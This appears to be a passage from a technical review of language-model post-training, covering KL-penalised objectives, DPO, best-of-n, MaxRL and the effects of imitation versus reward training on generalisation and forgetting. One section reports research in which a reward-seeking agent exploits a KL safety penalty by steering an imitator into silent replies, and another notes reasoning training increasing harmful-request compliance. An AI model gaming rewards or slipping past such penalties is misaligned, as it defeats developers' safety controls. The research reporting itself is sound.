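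A value model addresses the problem more directly. An accurate one would predict 0.60 at the start of the median task and still 0.60 after a shared opening line. Once the program had returned a single middle element for lists of even length, the prediction would drop to 0. The tokens that caused the drop would have an advantage of −0.60, and the opening line's would be 0. However, *DeepSeekMath* points out that usually only the last token receives a score, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

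VinePPO, reviewed in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), replaces the value model with sampled continuations. It stops at points within an output, has the model write several continuations from each, and uses their average reward as the value at that point. VinePPO beat ordinary PPO on GSM8K and MATH in its developers' tests, but the number of extra continuations grows with the length of the output. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) keeps a learned value model and puts privileged information in its prompt to make its predictions more accurate. The paper reports better credit assignment for individual tokens and faster policy improvement.

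### How much initial probability is enough

All of these methods need some samples to score better than others. Ranzato and colleagues worked with sentences of 10 to 30 words and a vocabulary of about 10,000, which allow at least 10⁴⁰ different sentences. A model with random parameters would almost never write a good one, so they started from a model trained by imitation and gradually moved towards training on scores.

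Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much reinforcement learning depends on the target output's starting probability. The task was to produce one exact string, a film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". They compared unmodified models with copies fine-tuned to plant or suppress the quotation. A sparse reward was positive only if the output contained the whole string. A dense reward also gave partial credit, with more credit the fewer single-character edits it would take to turn the output into the target.

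They repeated the comparison with a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The sparse reward checked only the final answer. For the dense reward, a second language model checked for five intermediate steps, with more credit for later ones.

| Task and unmodified model | Correct before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | above 98% |
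| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

With the sparse reward, Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. This plateau is expected because the policy gradient pushes on a rare output roughly in proportion to its probability, so growth is slow at first and speeds up as successes become more common. A model that starts at 0.48% should therefore need about seven times as long as one that starts at 3.52%, so Qwen3-1.7B may have failed partly because its run was too short.

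The unmodified models differ in size and family as well as in starting probability, so the planted copies give a cleaner comparison. When Clay and colleagues raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting probability from 0.48% to 14%, training with the same sparse reward increased it to 98.7%. The threshold varies between tasks, however, as a starting probability of 3.5% was enough for the quotation but 3.9% was not enough for the mathematics problem.

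The dense reward helps because it gives different scores to outputs that all fail. If one attempt gets half the quotation right and another gets a third, the first has the higher advantage, and training shifts the model towards it. Later samples are then closer to the full quotation. On the AIME problem, the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one Clay and colleagues had used for planting. They take this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only select among behaviours a model already has.

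Their evidence supports learning from a very low starting probability, but no model that began at 0.00% ever produced the target, even with the dense reward. On the AIME problem, the suppressed copy raised its average reward to about 0.6 without ever giving the correct answer, 117. The scoring rule gives exactly 0.6 for 118, so the model may have settled on that answer.

Partial credit also has drawbacks. Some copies with the planted quotation were less accurate under the dense reward than under the sparse one, probably because an almost correct quotation already earned most of the reward. The mathematics reward depended on a hand-written list of steps for a single problem whose solution Clay and colleagues already knew, and few real tasks come with such a list.

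## The penalty for leaving the starting model, and methods between imitation and reward

Developers who train on a score often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. For a given prompt, they maximise

F = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution, and several methods that mix imitation with reward are different ways of approaching it.

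### The best model under the penalty

Multiply each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Call the resulting distribution π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. With this in place of r in the objective, the logarithms of π₀ cancel, leaving

F = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

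Z does not depend on π, so F is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this argument, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier.

In the median example, a program that passes the known tests gets a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, this reward multiplies the program's starting probability by e², or about 7.39, before rescaling.

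| Output | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward/β) | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 3.695 | 0.764 | 0.833 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.083 | 0 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| D | 0.01 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

The expected reward rises from 0.60 to 0.917. The divergence from the starting model is 0.26, which gives a penalty of 0.13, so F is 0.788. Eliminating B would raise the expected reward to 1 but lower F to 0.745.

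Developers usually subtract β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] from each output's reward and run an ordinary policy gradient on the result. At the optimum, this adjusted reward is 0.788 for all four programs, so every advantage is zero and training stops.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. They point out that without a penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, and the objective doesn't reward variety among them. For the median prompt, a model that always wrote D would be as good as one that always wrote A. Even a tiny penalty breaks that tie, because the optimum then keeps A, C and D in their starting proportions, so D stays rare only because it was rare in the starting model.

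The best β varies between tasks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with β = 0.3 had a pass@8 of 0.825 on one task but 0.207 on another. A method that rehearses earlier correct solutions reached 0.816 on the second task.

### Forward and reverse divergence

Imitation minimises the forward divergence, KL(data ‖ model). Reward training with the penalty minimises a reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ π*), as the rewritten objective shows. The forward divergence is large when the target often produces something that the model almost never does, and the reverse divergence is large when the roles are swapped.

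Suppose a target splits nearly all its probability between two good programs, and we can only choose between a model that favours one of them and a model that spreads its probability evenly.

| | Target | Concentrated model | Even model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good program | 0.495 | 0.98 | 0.333 |
| Second good program | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.333 |
| Faulty program | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.333 |
| KL(target ‖ model) | | 1.59 | 0.36 |
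| KL(model ‖ target) | | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favours the even model, which covers both good programs but is wrong a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the concentrated model, which is nearly always right but almost never produces the second program. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mode covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking", where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

The choice of direction matters here because neither model can match the target, and only a model that matched it would have zero divergence in both directions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a few outputs to the combination of reverse KL and a model that cannot represent its target.

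GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is often the larger problem. Differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so at β = 0.001 a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an output's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When rewards are equal, outputs keep their starting proportions at every β, so A remains 5.6 times as probable as C. Even a training method that reached this optimum would therefore produce little variety.

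Their remedy raises the reward of good but rare outputs until each has the same probability under the target as a common good output. In their experiments, it improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. At β = 0.5, C would need an extra reward of 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.09) = 0.86 to match A. But if we use the known tests to decide which programs are good, D gets a bonus too, and its share of the target rises from 1.5% to 32%. Spreading probability over everything that scores well is safe only if the score distinguishes C from D.

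Another proposal is to reverse the direction of the penalty. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with a reverse-KL penalty produced a single style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty produced several. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty creates a new target, which may also be concentrated, rather than making training minimise a forward divergence to the old one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that if one strategy starts with 50% of the probability and scores at least 1 point more than every other, it still ends up with at least 95% under a forward-KL penalty with β of 0.1 or less. This is compatible with the experiment because the effect of the penalty depends on β and on the gaps between rewards.

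Minimising the forward divergence to π* directly would avoid the problem, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that this requires samples from π*, which are hard to obtain.

### Filtering and best-of-n

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is one simple way to approximate such samples. It draws outputs from the starting model, discards those that fail some criterion and trains by imitation on the rest. If a careful reviewer keeps only A and C, a model that perfectly imitates the remaining programs writes A 85% of the time and C 15%.

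The training is ordinary imitation, but the reviewer already scores each program 1 or 0 by keeping or discarding it. If the known tests are the filter instead, D is also kept, and the imitator writes A, C and D with probabilities of 0.833, 0.150 and 0.017. These probabilities are exactly the optimum of the penalised objective as β approaches zero. The choice of filter therefore matters more here than the choice between imitation and a policy gradient.

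Best-of-n applies a score without training. The starting model writes n outputs, and the software returns the one with the highest reward. For the median prompt, the best of four programs fails the tests only if all four are B, and the probability of that is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Every request requires n outputs, but developers can avoid this by training a model to imitate the selected outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2.

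Many papers had given the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is close when each output is very improbable, as long texts usually are, and n is not too large. It can be far off when the same outputs keep recurring. In the median example with n = 4, the formula gives 0.64 and the true value is 0.40. With n = 100 it gives 3.62, although the divergence in this example cannot exceed ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, whatever n is.

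They also prove that best-of-n beats a single output from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4. Several earlier studies they cite found that, for a given divergence, best-of-n improved quality at least as much as reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is therefore a demanding baseline for any method that needs a training run.

### Direct preference optimisation

People can also judge outputs by comparing them in pairs. Developers usually train a reward model to predict these comparisons, then run reinforcement learning on its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

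Their method, DPO, starts from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The formula for the optimum gives each reward as β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Z is a sum over every possible output and is far too expensive to compute, but both outputs answer the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference. Developers can then put the model π in place of π* and fit it directly to the comparisons. For a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂, the loss is

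−ln σ( β ln[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β ln[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

Suppose people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0.5, the average loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is 7.39 times its starting value of 1.25, or 9.2. The optimum in the table has the same ratio.

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue.

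DPO resembles imitation because it trains on a fixed dataset. But if every comparison favours A over B, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability of A relative to B grows, whatever the value of β, so the comparisons no longer keep the model near its starting point.

### Training on the model's own samples

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates text and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token. Training minimises KL(student ‖ teacher) on that text. The student learns to match the teacher, as in imitation, but the samples come from the current student, as in reinforcement learning.

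This method is a special case of the penalised objective, with β = 1 and the reward ln[p_T(y)/π₀(y)], where p_T is the teacher's distribution. The optimum is then π₀(y) × p_T(y)/π₀(y) = p_T(y). The student gets feedback on every token, but it also inherits the teacher's faults, and reverse KL tends to concentrate its probability on fewer outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* found that outputs became less varied in a version where the model acts as its own teacher.

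*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a pass-or-fail reward instead. If p is the model's chance of passing on one prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average of p over prompts, while maximum likelihood would raise the average of ln p. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets 100 times the weight it has in ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with a 60% pass rate gets 1.7 times.

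The paper proves that the gradient of ln p is the average of ∇ ln π over successful outputs only. This is also the gradient for imitating the model's own filtered samples. To estimate it, the method, MaxRL, adds up the gradients of the successful outputs and divides by the number of successes, where REINFORCE would divide by the number of samples. The logarithm expands into a series of pass@k terms:

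ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. With N samples, MaxRL uses the first N terms, so extra samples improve both the objective and the accuracy of its estimate.

The practical version also subtracts a baseline. If one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 7 and each failure's is −1, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. MaxRL did better than GRPO on all the models and tasks tested, and it needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time for the same result. MaxRL gives more weight to hard prompts, but for a single prompt its exact gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary one, so it does not help C catch up with A.

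### Imitation as a policy gradient

Wu and colleagues rewrite imitation as a policy gradient in which each demonstration has an implicit reward of one over its probability under the model. They call this a theoretical lens, and it does not change the training itself. To offset the large rewards for improbable demonstrations, they multiply each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, treating this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. They call this method dynamic fine-tuning (DFT).

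DFT multiplies the gradient of ln p by p, which gives the gradient of p, so it maximises the probability of each demonstrated token rather than the logarithm that ordinary imitation maximises. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after DFT on the same data. On the Olympiad problems among them, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

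DFT gives less weight to tokens that are improbable under the model, whereas MaxRL gives more weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. Both may be sensible, because an improbable token in a demonstration may be noise, while a rare success in MaxRL has passed a check.

The same weighting should make DFT worse at teaching facts that a model does not know. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a result of this kind on medical questions. After training on 10,000 examples, LLaMA-2-7B scored 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 29.2% with DFT, compared with 31.4% before training. The paper attributes the fall to a feedback loop in which DFT concentrates on examples to which the model already assigns high probability and drifts away from the rest. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model raised the score to 42.0%. With 100,000 examples,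 DFT overtook ordinary fine-tuning even without the penalty, so the problem is at least partly due to limited data.

Demonstrations can also supply a reward for later training. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that imitation is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They score each token by how much its log probability rose during the second half of fine-tuning, then run REINFORCE with those scores as rewards. When they changed the rate in a correct overtime pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low score. The extra stage improved instruction-following across four base models without new demonstrations.

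### When reward training and direct fitting coincide

It is not obvious why training a reward model first should help when the policy could learn directly from the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares the two routes. The offline route fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons, as DPO does. The online route fits a reward model to the same comparisons, then uses it to score new samples from the policy.

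They prove that both routes lead to the same policy if policies and reward models are equally expressive and the optimisation is exact. Every policy defines a reward model, which scores an output by its log probability. Conversely, if a bonus for randomness replaces the penalty, the best policy for a reward model has log probabilities equal to the rewards minus a constant. The constant cancels when outputs are compared, so this policy fits the data exactly as well as the reward model. No other policy can fit better, because it would define a better reward model. A similar result holds with a starting model and a KL penalty if the model can represent the optimum.

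New samples do not change this conclusion, because the reward model that labels them was trained only on the original comparisons. The argument does not apply when a program checks every new output, because each check can provide information that was not in the data.

Swamy and colleagues next tested the prediction on summarisation, using Pythia language models. Both routes started from the same model, used the same human comparisons and trained with DPO under the same settings. For the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online route did clearly better. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. The researchers then examined five possible explanations for the online advantage.

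| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Samples from the current model are valuable in themselves | They contain no new human judgements |
| Offline training controls the distance from the starting model less well | Both routes used the same penalty, and in earlier work an added KL penalty did not fully close the gap |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped |
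| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's outputs |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs | They did, but they were also better on familiar ones, which this explanation does not account for |

Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute.

### Checking and generating

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an output is often simpler than generating one. In a maze, a judge only has to see whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a guide has to know the right direction at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will become accurate with less data than a policy fitted directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The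 2026 version of the paper concludes that the online route needs less data for these reasons.

This is consistent with the theorem because both routes can represent the same solutions, but those solutions may be harder to learn by one route than by the other. Turning a reward into a policy takes a whole reinforcement learning run, and a policy fitted directly has to learn the result of that run from the comparisons. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at choosing the best of n summaries as reward models the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation.

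The explanation also predicts that the online advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long and needed almost no planning, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was the ROUGE-L overlap with a human-written summary. A perfect checker would need the human summary for every prompt, and a generator that had those summaries could copy them out. Online training gave no improvement here.

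Both results match the prediction, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries also leave little room for errors to compound or for the policy to move beyond its data. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the human summary for a new prompt, so inaccurate scores may explain the failure. A cleaner test would vary how hard outputs are to check while keeping output length and reward-model accuracy fixed.

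The explanation would be weaker if online methods kept their advantage on tasks where checking is no simpler than generating. It would also be weaker if the advantage remained with unlimited comparisons, since the policy should eventually learn everything directly from enough data. In the summarisation experiment, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the dataset was still far too small, which is plausible but makes the prediction hard to refute in practice. They also expect a larger online advantage on long tasks that require planning, and equal performance on those tasks would be easier to observe.

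### What closeness to an imitator permits

The KL penalty is also used for safety, to keep the trained model close to a starting model that imitates people who would never do something harmful. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this closeness does not rule out the harm.

Imitation makes KL(demonstrators ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(trained model ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(trained model ‖ demonstrators). Suppose the programmers who wrote the median data had never written D, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because the data cannot rule D out. This error makes KL(demonstrators ‖ imitator) only 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A trained model that always writes D then has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the programmers.

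Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable account of the demonstrators and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each account, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. The second account is longer only by the code for the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. No past data can count against it, because the event has never happened. The imitator must therefore give the switch some probability, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this with a KL penalty that does not grow with the length of the episode. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and they become rarer extremely slowly.

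To look for a similar effect in a real model, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The open language model Mixtral served as the starting model and also wrote the student's replies, and the agent was rewarded for how positive those replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and once both sides were silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty turns, and staying silent after that added almost no KL divergence.

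With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but could not fully adopt it. GPT-3.5 still chose the untrained model's transcripts over this agent's 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind would have such a silent teacher. Empty turns were at least as frequent in longer episodes, although the divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to track the total divergence of an episode.

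The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent steering an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely display. It does not show that the most rewarding policies are generally simple, which the argument also depends on. The idealised imitator is impossible to build.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the demonstrators gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true account is among the plausible ones, anything the demonstrators would never do has a probability of zero, and no finite KL budget allows it. Nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate this imitator, and ruling out everything people would not do could also rule out solutions better than theirs.

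## What each kind of training does to a model's abilities

Researchers compare imitation with reward training by training one copy of the same model with each method. They may test how well each copy handles tasks unlike its training data, how much it has forgotten, or whether it can solve problems that the original could not. In early experiments, reward training generalised better and caused less forgetting, but researchers later traced much of that advantage to the data each method had used. Researchers still disagree about whether reward training gives a model new abilities.

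### Generalisation

The claim that imitation memorises while reward training generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that takes text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets using compass words such as "north". The researchers then tested it under new rules, which they stated in the prompt. Jacks, queens and kings now counted as 11, 12 and 13, and "left" and "right" replaced the compass words.

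| Task under the changed rule | Before | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are shares of games solved, and the navigation figures are shares of correct steps. Reward training helped and imitation hurt in every case. However, the reward training started from a model that had already learned the output format by imitation, so the experiment supports using reward training after imitation, not instead of it.

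The collapse happened because the rule never changed in the training data, so a model could learn the task while ignoring the sentence that stated the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with the same card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen and Llama models on demonstrations that always used the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt called for numbers instead, both models scored zero. When the researchers kept the new prompt but scored only the old words as correct, the models succeeded 93% and 90% of the time, which showed that they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the new instruction.

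To fix this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four moves with random words in each training example and stated what each word meant in the prompt. Success with numbered moves rose from zero to about 90%. Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles, but demonstrations that included written reasoning did. After training on a 6 × 6 grid with one box, models trained with both changes solved 40% and 30% of puzzles on a 10 × 10 grid with two boxes, while the reward-trained models solved 10% and 2%. In all the tests with changed rules or harder problems, reward training did better only once, when Llama had to combine five cards instead of four.

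This comparison is probably biased in favour of imitation. The reward-trained Llama solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on, so that run had largely failed. None of the reward-trained models had the benefit of varied prompts. The written reasoning also came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reward on each task.

Short training runs can make imitation look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning, all with correct final answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but improved little on some other tests and got worse on others. This matched the earlier reports. Over eight passes, however, scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and ended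 above the starting model's. Accuracy went from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 46.8%. Overfitting became severe only when Ren and colleagues combined sixteen passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

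The content of the demonstrations mattered too. Lower-quality solutions from the NuminaMath dataset reduced the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Written reasoning from a toy arithmetic game unrelated to programming raised it to 43.8%. The researchers suggest that habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach carry over between subjects. Weaker models gained little from the same demonstrations and tended to copy only their length.

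The training on long reasoning that produced these gains also made the models comply more often with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the demonstrations left out the reasoning.

### Matching the amount of data

Reward training usually gets more data than imitation, because it samples several solutions to each problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others covering science, planning and other kinds of reasoning. GRPO with eight samples per problem raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the others. Training the model to imitate one correct solution per problem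 did about as well on mathematics but worse on the others. The researchers then enlarged the imitation dataset.

| Imitation data | Solutions | General reasoning compared with reward training |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | About 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct solutions as reward training used | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many solutions in total, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About equal |
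| The same total, with 90% from the reward-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Better |

Hou and colleagues suggest that imitating wrong solutions helps because these solutions still contain correct steps. They also used a language model to label the method behind each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on the general reasoning tests.

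The best data came mostly from the reward-trained model. Even with one solution per problem, training on its solutions led to better generalisation than training on those of Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A developer who wanted this dataset would therefore have to run reward training first. Imitation can pass on what reward training found, but the experiment does not show that it could have replaced the search.

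Part of the original gap may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the reward-trained model scored 45.7% and the model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the imitating model's answers were probably in a form the scoring program could not read. This benchmark would account for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages.

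### Forgetting

Training on a new task often damages old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old performance that imitation and reward training could reach. As reward-trained models improved on the new task, their old performance stayed nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty. Models trained by imitation to the same accuracy lost much more, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

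The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. Developers can track it during training without testing old abilities.

The researchers studied this relationship most closely in a toy task. They taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of answers were fully correct. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on clothing. A quadratic curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the results of imitation and reward training fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%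 of the variation.

The median example shows how two equally accurate models can differ in divergence. A model that writes only A and C, in their original proportions, has a KL(π ‖ π₀) of 0.53, while a model that always writes C has a divergence of 2.41. Both are always correct. (In the toy task, this direction of the divergence predicted forgetting almost as well, with a fit of 0.93.) Reward training strengthens correct outputs that the model already produces, so it tends to stay near the first solution. Imitation follows its demonstrations, so a dataset containing only C would lead to the second.

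Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient reaches the closest fully correct model. The proof treats training as repeatedly refitting the model to its own successful outputs, but ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. In the median example, they raise A by a larger factor than C, which changes the original proportions.

If divergence determines forgetting, a model that imitates the right data should forget as little as a reward-trained one. For the digit task, the researchers calculated which fully correct labels were closest to the starting network's own answers. A network that imitated those labels forgot less than the reward-trained one. In another test, a model that imitated a reward-trained model's outputs had the same trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting.

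A further experiment tested whether reward training forgets less because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like ordinary imitation. Sampling from the current model was therefore the important difference.

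Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared GRPO with imitation of correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. Gains and losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss means an improvement.

| New task | Gain from imitation | Loss on other tasks | Gain from GRPO | Loss on other tasks |
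|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Plain REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little.

### Why training on fresh samples preserves old abilities

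Chen and colleagues doubt that divergence from the starting model fully explains forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. The correlation may be weak partly because it pools different tasks. When Llama-3.2-1B imitated its own correct answers on the arithmetic puzzles, it reached a divergence of 797 and lost 25 points elsewhere. When it did the same on general knowledge, it reached only 39 but lost 35 points. There are also exceptions within a single task. When the same model imitated the larger model's answers on general knowledge, its divergence was higher, at 48, but it lost only 29 points.

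Surprisingly, a model can forget a lot when trained on its own correct answers. These answers are about as close to the starting model as training data can be, but the trained model still ended up far from it, whereas GRPO reached a divergence of only 4 on the same task. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write a new set of answers at the start of each pass, forgetting was mild or absent. A plausible reason is that repeated training on a fixed dataset pushes a model past the distribution the data came from, while fresh samples reveal the drift and allow training to correct it.

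Chen and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the KL divergence. Reward training minimises a reverse divergence, which concentrates probability on fewer outputs. In a simulation where the model had a single peak of probability, this caused more forgetting, as one might expect. The researchers then gave the model two peaks, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. The reverse divergence moved the second peak to the new target and left the old one almost intact, whereas the forward divergence drew probability away from the old peak. When the new target was far from both peaks, the reverse divergence caused forgetting too. By this account, reward training preserves old abilities best when the model can already do something close to the new task.

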